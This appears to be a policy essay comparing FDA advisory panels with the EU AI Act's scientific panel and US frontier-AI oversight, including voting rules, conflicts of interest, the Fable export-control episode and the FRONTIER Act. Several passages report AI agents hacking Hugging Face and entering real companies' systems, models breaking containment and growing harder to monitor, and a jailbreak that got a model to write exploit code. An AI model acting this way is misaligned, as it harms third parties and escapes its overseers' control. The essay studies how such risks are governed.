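The FDA went against three of its panels' seven votes in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved the cancer drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes and rejected SI-6603, an injection for slipped discs, after a positive one. Jefferies put the rate for 2020 to 2024 at 16 per cent. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the 2025 count is weak evidence that the agency had become more willing to overrule its advisers.

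There is stronger evidence that the FDA had lost interest in consulting its panels. By September 2025 it had held seven committee meetings of any kind since the change of administration in January, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, told an industry conference that he wanted to stop holding panels on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he said the meetings took a tremendous amount of work and were mainly useful for showing the public how the agency reasoned. He thought the rejection letters that the FDA had begun to publish served the same purpose. He wanted to keep the committees for general questions, such as how to measure whether any drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy works.

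Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, answered that a rejection letter explains a decision already made, while a meeting asks for advice before the agency decides. Bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch added that outside experts may ask questions that neither the company nor the agency has thought of. This fits Canen and Iaryczower's finding that members' questions were more informative than prepared presentations. Tidmarsh's idea about general questions has some merit, because a panel that decides how to judge a class of products before any company applies can't bias its answer towards a particular applicant. But general advice does not replace a judgment on the evidence for a particular drug.

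In 2022, Marty Makary called it "a slap in the face to science" to authorise Covid boosters for young teenagers without consulting the vaccine committee. As FDA commissioner, he also used another format, handpicked panels, to discuss menopause hormones and antidepressants, and critics found the panels one-sided.

No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when the FDA asked its cancer advisers about two AstraZeneca drugs. One consultant in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* thought it was too early to call this a return. But by the summer meetings were frequent again, and several concerned products that the FDA had already turned away. In June a panel unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had at first declined to review (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). A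 panel considered RP1 in July.

The FDA cancelled a panel on Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne in July 2025 and then rejected the therapy. When a panel met a year later, it decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits, as Fidler (2026) reports in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*. If the original meeting had gone ahead and reached the same conclusion, the FDA's rejection would have had outside support from the start.

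These meetings gave companies something like an appeal, but only because the FDA chose to hold them. If an agency calls a panel mainly when its leaders are ready to change their minds, it will agree with its panels very often.

### Whether panels should vote

Robert Califf, FDA commissioner until January 2025, once suggested that committees might do better to discuss products without voting on them. A yes-or-no vote can hide a member's doubts, and news reports tend to give the vote count without the discussion.

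In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read 990 explanations that members of the cancer committee gave for their votes between 2008 and 2022. Only 92 (9.3 per cent) described the choice as difficult, including one from a member who said it had been "51-49 in my head".

The wording of the question made a large difference. Members reported difficulty about 4 per cent of the time when the FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug, 9 per cent when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and 19 per cent when it asked whether to keep or withdraw an approved use. One member believed that a drug worked and deserved approval, but struggled because the FDA had asked about benefits and risks instead.

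Greenberg and colleagues conclude that difficulty is not in itself a reason to change yes-or-no voting. That seems right, but a member can also find a vote easy and still leave out something important. The aducanumab panel could answer "uncertain", and its members did so in 13 of their 44 votes. They were judging an unusually confusing set of trials, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere. A middle option also has a drawback, because the agency has to decide what "uncertain" means. If approval needs a fixed number of yes votes, an "uncertain" vote has the same effect as a no.

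In a survey of more than 400 current and former panel members, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 95 per cent wanted to keep votes on a product's benefits and risks. Members are hardly neutral about their own influence, but there is a better reason to keep votes. Without a count, the agency has to describe what its panel thought. When Cavazzoni announced the approval of aducanumab, she wrote that "the expert community has offered differing perspectives". Anyone who looked up the last vote could see that members of the FDA's own panel had differed little. If the explanation for the wider discussions after 2007 is correct, a vote also gives members a reason to ask questions beforehand.

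### Binding votes, advice and published reasons

The aducanumab case is a reason to consider whether the panel's vote should bind the agency. Officials face pressure from companies, patients and politicians, and a binding vote would let them point to a decision they could not change.

A binding vote would not have stopped aducanumab. None of the four questions put to the panel was about approval, and the FDA accepted the panel's answer on the trials before approving the drug for its effect on plaques. A vote can bind the agency only on the question the panel was asked, so the law would also have to specify the questions and when a panel must meet. Otherwise, an agency that disliked being bound could stop calling meetings. Congress required panel review for most decisions on medical devices in 1976 and repealed the requirement in 1990. Daval and Kesselheim note that it may never have been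 practical, given how many devices the FDA handles.

A binding approval is harder to defend than a binding rejection, because it could force an agency to license a product after its own staff had found a fault that the panel never considered. If only rejections are binding, a product needs approval from both the panel and the agency. By majority vote, the seven-member panel from the earlier examples approves 87.4 per cent of safe systems and 12.6 per cent of unsafe ones. If the agency is equally reliable and its errors are independent of the panel's, requiring both approvals lets through 76 per cent of safe systems and under 2 per cent of unsafe ones. The real gain in safety would be smaller, because the panel and the agency read much of the same evidence.

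If a panel's rejection were binding, applicants would also need a way to seek a second vote. Daval and colleagues found six drugs that panels reviewed again after voting against them, and all six won a favourable second vote. Of the 66 drugs that panels opposed, the FDA approved only 8 within a year of the vote. For many of the drugs approved later, a binding rejection would have meant another panel meeting rather than a permanent refusal.

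Advisory votes avoid these problems and leave one authority accountable for the result. The European Commission is similarly free to decide how to act on an alert from its AI panel. But the authority can ignore good advice without explaining why. A 1997 law requires the FDA to document its reasons for decisions on committee recommendations, but the agency does not routinely publish them. Daval's team proposes that the FDA respond publicly to the panel's objections, much as agencies respond to public comments on a new rule.

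The FDA's review of aducanumab is one model for explaining a decision against a panel. It included a point-by-point response to the advisory committee, which the agency does not usually provide. The explanation did not make the approval a good decision, but it let critics see exactly where the agency had departed from the question before the panel.

A duty to give reasons would therefore be more useful if the authority also had to consult the panel before relying on an argument the panel has not considered. The FDA had time to do this with aducanumab, because seven months passed between the vote and the approval, and a meeting needs only 15 days' notice. The same rule could cover new evidence. When advisers voted to defer a decision on the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer until further trial results came in, the FDA waited for the results but then approved that use without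 consulting the advisers about them. Advisers also voted to defer decisions on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and the FDA approved those without waiting for the results.

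## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

Unlike an FDA committee, which answers questions the agency chooses, the European Union's scientific panel on AI can also raise a danger on its own initiative. If its members suspect that a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, poses a risk across the EU, they can vote to send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office. The office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for these models under the EU's 2024 AI Act.

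Developers do not need the panel's permission to offer a model in Europe, and a model stays available unless the Commission acts. A high voting threshold therefore makes the panel slower to issue warnings, whereas it makes a panel that approves products more cautious.

### How the Commission chose the members

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which the Commission adopted in March 2025, sets out the detailed rules and limits the panel to 60 members.

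Under the regulation, each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three members on the panel. The Commission may leave a country out if no suitable candidate applies or if including it would leave the panel without expertise it needs. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four fifths of the seats, which is 48 of 60.

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) writes that the quotas came from the member states. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the work, and urged the Commission to use the exception. The Commission hardly used it. Its list of members includes someone from every EU country, and Liechtenstein is the only quota country without a seat. Quota countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum.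 The other eleven members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Outsiders can't tell whether the quotas kept out better candidates, because the Commission publishes the names only of those it appointed.

The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

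### What the members can decide

The table gives the support that the regulation requires on a panel of 60.

| Decision | Support needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with outsiders | 3 members | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask for a developer's documents | A rapporteur and 20 members | The AI Office may refuse |
| Adopt the panel's own rules | 31 members | The secretariat must agree |
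| Issue a qualified alert | 31 members | The AI Office acts or closes the alert |

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat. As part of the secretariat, the AI Office has a say in the voting rules of the panel responsible for warning it. The secretariat also manages members' conflicts of interest. The Commission picks the rapporteurs, the members who lead particular tasks, after consulting the chair.

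This arrangement has practical reasons, since the 60 members have other jobs and somebody has to organise their work. The AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and they can begin work on an alert whenever they like. But the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it.

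### From a suspicion to a qualified alert

The panel can issue an alert if its members have reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which depends mainly on how capable the model is (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert must give the developer's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

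Once 31 members have voted for an alert, the panel sends it through a secure system. The AI Office then has two weeks to deal with it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel supplies it, because the alert doesn't count as complete until then.

The AI Office can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself, or ask the developer to take measures such as reducing the risk. It must first inform the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* describes enforcement measures that escalate to fines and removal from the market.

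If the AI Office decides to do none of this, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to explain why, although it must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents. The FDA answered its committee's objections point by point when it approved aducanumab, but the Commission could close an alert without answering any of the panel's objections, even if 31 experts had supported it.

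### Who gets to see the developer's documents

To request documents, the rapporteur needs the support of a third of the panel. She must show that she needs the documents to do her task and is asking for no more than it requires. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and normally decides within two weeks. If it agrees, it prepares a request that the Commission sends to the developer.

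Only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help, normally two, may read the documents the developer sends back. The other 57 members can vote on an alert without having seen them. All 60 have signed a declaration of confidentiality, so the limit adds protection by keeping the number of readers small. It also weakens the panel's judgment, because the other members have little chance of catching anything the three readers miss. When those members vote, they may be judging how far to trust the three readers rather than the evidence itself.

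A small group preparing an alert on its own initiative may find it even harder to get information. Only a rapporteur can request documents, and the Commission doesn't have to appoint one. The group can still base an alert on published research or a member's own tests.

The Commission may also hire a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the Commission thinks this work could affect her impartiality in a task she already has on the panel, it must give that task to someone else. She would probably know more about the model than almost anyone else on the panel, but the regulation doesn't settle whether she may still vote on an alert about it.

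### An absent member counts against an alert

An EU alert needs the votes of a majority of all the panel's members, so it takes 31 votes whether 60 members vote or 35. Being absent or abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting no. On an FDA committee, a majority of the voting members present is enough.

Suppose a model is dangerous and each voting member has a 70 per cent chance of recognising this, independently of the others. The table compares the EU's rule with a majority of those voting.

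| Members who vote | Alert passes with 31 votes | Alert passes with a majority of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 91.5% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 19.6% | 99.4% |

These chances would be less extreme if the members made the same mistakes, as people relying on one rapporteur probably would. Low attendance would still matter, because with 40 voters an alert needs the support of more than three quarters of them, a stricter rule than the regulation's phrase "simple majority" suggests.

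The regulation justifies the majority rule by the consequences an alert could have for the developer. That concern is fair, but an alert only obliges the AI Office to consider the matter and decide. A false alarm takes up some of the office's time and may embarrass the developer, while a missed warning could leave a dangerous model in use. If the threshold should depend on the relative harm of the two errors, as the jury models imply, a majority looks high.

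The threshold could be especially hard to reach for a specialised danger. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists eight fields, from cyberattacks to measuring the computing power used in training, and candidates had to prove expertise in only one. If eight members understand a biological risk and are all alarmed by it, they still have to persuade 23 people from other fields. But a low threshold might produce more alerts than the AI Office could handle. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

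The panel itself can't lower the threshold, because its own rules may add detail to the regulation but not override it. A worried minority still has some influence, since three members can ask for a hearing and 20 can back a rapporteur who wants to question the developer.

### When silence counts as consent

The regulation requires the panel to adopt rules on voting, "including through silence procedure". Under this procedure, somebody circulates a draft with a deadline, and anyone who has not objected by then counts as agreeing. International bodies use it to avoid calling a meeting for every small decision.

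Counting silence as a yes is a convenient way for a panel of 60 part-time members to approve a timetable or the minutes, but a poor way to judge evidence. Suppose twelve members read a draft opinion and nine of them object, while the other 48 never reply. The panel has then backed the opinion by 51 to 9, although three quarters of those who read it were against it. The AI Office could not tell from the result which members agreed, which felt unqualified to judge, and which had not opened the email.

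The number of objections needed to stop a draft matters a great deal. If one is enough, any of the 60 members can block a draft, but a draft that passes has at least drawn no objections. If it takes 30, hardly any of the drafts that the secretariat circulates will fail. Members also have to speak up to object but can agree by doing nothing, which adds to the pressure that led some FDA members to go along with their colleagues.

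It is also unclear whether silence could count towards the 31 votes for an alert. If it could, absent members would all count as supporting the alert instead of opposing it. Either reading counts them as having an opinion when they have given none. The panel could avoid this by sending out a ballot on which every member has to choose between yes, no and "I can't judge this", though it would still need 31 yes votes.

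The panel's rules of procedure should settle these points, and the regulation requires the Commission to publish them. The official page on the panel, which the European Commission last updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' names, biographies and declarations but no rules of procedure. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting later that month doesn't mention adopting any. Two related bodies already have rules. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives, has published its rules, and the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, adopted its own on 16 November.

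The regulation leaves open whether the panel's members vote simultaneously or in turn and whether the record shows who voted for what, and nobody outside the panel can check. It requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential parts, but doesn't mention vote counts, minority opinions or transcripts. Unless the panel's own rules require these to be published, the public could read an opinion without learning that 29 members had opposed it.

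### Ties to the companies that members judge

Under the regulation, a member may not be an employee of an AI provider, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence". The call for candidates is stricter and rules out any contractual relationship. Taken literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so the regulation's qualification makes sense, but it also gives the Commission a good deal of discretion. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that the rules on conflicts of interest had already changed significantly between an earlier draft and the final text.

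The ban applies only during a member's term. It doesn't cover earlier jobs, and Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, has a seat. It also doesn't stop members from joining a developer the day after their term ends, so it doesn't prevent the kind of later payments that complicated the record of FDA advisers. The rules don't ban members outright from owning shares, but members must declare larger holdings.

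The EU asks for more disclosure than the FDA does. Its form covers jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments, patents, public positions and the interests of spouses, children and parents. It also covers support for the member's research organisation. The AI Office compares applications with public information such as publications, and the Commission publishes the completed forms but asks search engines not to list them.

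The hardest cases are members who work for independent evaluators, which test models for developers, often before release. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked as a researcher at METR, another evaluator. The contract with the developer is usually held by the evaluator rather than its employee, and the regulation's ban refers only to the expert herself. As worded, the regulation therefore allows her to serve even if her salary depends partly on the developer's goodwill.

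The form covers some of these ties. Free access to a model seems to count as "non-monetary support" for her organisation, which she must declare. A testing fee is less like the form's examples, which are mostly grants and sponsorships, but it could fall under a final question about anything else that might undermine her independence.

A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. The Commission can reject her, or appoint her and keep her out of particular meetings, drafts or votes. It appointed Hobbhahn and Wijk, which shows that it doesn't regard a background in testing for developers as a bar to membership. It is unclear from the appointments whether either would have to stand aside in a case about a company their organisation had tested.

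Long before the Commission made its choice, people disagreed about whether panel members could have ties to AI companies. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that AI companies had invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly, and asked the Commission to avoid all conflicts of interest. Zenner thought the panel needed independent evaluators because they have experience finding out what models can do. He considered grants and testing contracts acceptable if enough other members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

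Zenner has the better argument about who should sit on the panel. People who have tested unreleased models know things that can't be learned from published papers, and the FDA studies gave little support for excluding everyone with any tie. If a case concerned a client of a member's employer, the Commission could let that member speak but not vote, as the FDA could under the 2007 law.

The threshold of 31 interferes with that solution. A member who stands aside still counts among the 60, so standing aside has the same effect as voting against the alert. If ten members stood aside because of ties to one developer, an alert about its models would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62 per cent. The more of the panel's experts a company worked with, the harder it would be for the panel to issue an alert about it. The Commission could correct this by amending the regulation to require a majority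 of the members entitled to vote on the case.

### The panel's first six months

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It already had a case to consider, because in July OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing login details that it took to be part of the exercise. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Anthropic reported similar incidents.

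The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss these losses of control. It also considered AI systems that help build their successors, and whether people can still monitor what new models do. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, took part and said the same day that Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

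Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. If the Act reaches a model only once its developer has put it on the market, the AI Office might have to close an alert about a system that the company uses internally, even if the panel's members thought it was very dangerous.

After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Since the Commission describes these as the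 AI Office's own requests, the panel appears to have advised on them without using its formal power, which would have required a rapporteur and 20 supporters.

The members met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited them to suggest other subjects. They spent the afternoon planning work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

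The Commission had reported no qualified alert by late November. The panel may have issued one unannounced, since the list of what the secretariat must publish doesn't name alerts. But an alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, because the companies had already disclosed the incidents, newspapers had covered them, and the Commission could demand documents without waiting for the panel.

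An alert would be more useful if members knew of a danger that the AI Office had missed. People who test models before release are the most likely to have such knowledge, but they may owe the developer confidentiality about what they found. The regulation protects the secrets that members learn through the panel, but it has no provision freeing them to tell the panel what they learned at work.

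## American release decisions without a standing panel

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's panel. American companies and officials have mostly settled questions about powerful AI systems through private contracts, government letters and voluntary agreements with outside evaluators. In 2025, however, two companies agreed to let an expert panel decide a question with billions of dollars at stake.

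### The panel on artificial general intelligence

For years, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI included a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is open to dispute. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a press report that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI more concretely, as systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion.

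A new agreement in October 2025 left the declaration of AGI to OpenAI but required an "independent expert panel" to verify it (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement gave no members, criteria or voting rule, and didn't say who would appoint the panel. A week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision themselves.

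OpenAI was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue and would continue to do so until the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20 per cent. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to the models and products would run through 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI.

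On these terms, OpenAI gained if the panel confirmed AGI and Microsoft gained if it did not, although Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI. The outcome could therefore have depended on how the members were appointed. If each company had named half of them and they had all sided with the company that appointed them, whoever broke the tie would have decided which company gained. Only OpenAI could start the process, so the panel could not have recognised AGI unless OpenAI chose to declare it.

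In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, the revenue share continues through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so the payments can be settled without expert judgment. The announcement doesn't mention the panel, but Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was dead.

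### An executive order with no seats for outside experts

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order behind the government's voluntary testing scheme, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Outside experts have no formal part in this decision, and outsiders can't check it because the benchmarks are classified.

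The government's testing period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. Testing may therefore happen well before a public launch, while the developer can still change the safeguards.

The order creates no licensing power. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. Anthropic released its next models on 9 June.

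### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards, and Anthropic described it as "safe for general use". Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, with help from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

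On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. The letter didn't give specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

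The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, blocking Fable did very little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but another laboratory with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test.

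On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. The department wrote in a letter that it had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

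By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to the company's security commitments. The filter addressed the jailbreak, but much of what else Anthropic promised had little to do with it, so other developers can't tell what they would have to do in the same position.

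### The legal power and the missing reasons

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

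It is doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be an export if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on a large number of Fable's answers. But its rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a release of technology, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

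Officials have said little about who judged the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). He also said no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

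However, Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's decision to act on the center's advice is hard to explain, unless the center reached that view only after the order. A published assessment would resolve this.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, called the informal process "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". It argued that under a formal system the government would at least have had to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. The complaint about missing reasons fits the record well. Cato also expects the government to punish companies that refuse voluntary tests. Fable is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had let the government test it before the launch. However, Kessler told Congress that companies now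 knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's procedure.

An FDA-style panel, with its 15 days' notice, would have been too slow for this case, because the controls lasted only 18 days. Outside experts could still have compared Fable with other models within a few days if somebody had chosen them in advance.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give licensed private organisations the job of judging AI developers. It would cover companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

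An under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary must find their plans for judging developers adequate. The bill provides for expert panels, but only to advise on granting and revoking these licences. It leaves the panels' formation to later regulations and sets no rules for how their members vote.

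Each developer chooses its own verifier from those with a licence. The bill requires the developer to "retain" the verifier, which suggests that the developer pays, but it has no explicit rule on payment. The under secretary would write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding. The bill is clearer about the separate auditors who check whether a company follows its published safety framework. Developers may pay these auditors, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

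Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, wants a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could improve their methods, but it could also reward leniency. Suppose each of three verifiers had an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly passing an inadequate framework. If all three voted, a majority would pass it 22 per cent of the time. If the developer could instead ask each verifier in advance and hire one that was willing to pass it, the framework would pass 66 per cent of the time.

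The bill has some protection against this. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. That could provide a second opinion if a different verifier did it, but the bill doesn't require this.

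### One verifier's finding and a panel's vote

A verifier would see far more than an FDA committee member does. It could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to the developer's systems year-round, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally. It must report at least every six months.

But the report contains one organisation's conclusion, signed by one responsible person. If three of the organisation's seven specialists disagreed with the conclusion, the government might never know. That person must certify that the report leaves out nothing material, which might cover a serious dissent, but the bill doesn't mention dissents.

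The verifier also judges the company's safety framework and practices rather than voting on each release. If a new model invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days after reaching that conclusion to report it, by which time the model may already be on sale.

The standard requires a value judgment. Protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. On a simple reading, a model worth $20 billion to society would pass even with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble, and a panel's vote would at least show how many of its members refused it.

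A negative report would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about the problems, and the verifier would then have a week to give its opinion of the response. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could suspend the model.

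These suspensions would have clearer rules than the Fable order did. The Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, but would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and, if the developer asked for a hearing, show it the evidence there. For a longer suspension, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and publish it with any necessary redactions.

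However, the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish a preliminary order, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until a final order replaced it. The whole Fable episode could have fitted within the preliminary period. The Secretary would have had to publish his reasons if he had withdrawn the order, but the public might have learned nothing if he had let it expire.

The bill would also be the only legal basis for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

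### The bill's progress and Anthropic's draft

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In September, OpenAI backed the bill's independent audit requirement, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

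Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under that draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

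The two bills differ on whether a model stays available until a final decision. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model before hearing the company's objections, so a mistaken alarm harms the company and its customers. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the government has convinced a judge, which puts the public at risk if the alarm is justified. Anthropic's rule would have prevented the sudden loss of Fable, but a danger could spread within hours while a judge needs days to understand it.

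### What evaluators inside the companies may publish

Both companies have also given outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from the evaluator METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

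The table compares these agreements with the FRONTIER Act's rules for verifiers.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each | Whatever the assessment reasonably requires |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Only for listed reasons, and the government can review them |
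| Holding back a report | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay | The developer must publish it within 30 days |

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report under Anthropic's terms, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had no veto, and METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

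METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and which conclusions depended on it. Readers know where the gaps are, but they can't judge the missing evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. Members of an expert panel who saw only the public version would have to decide how far to trust METR, much as most members of the EU's panel have to trust the few colleagues who may read a developer's documents.

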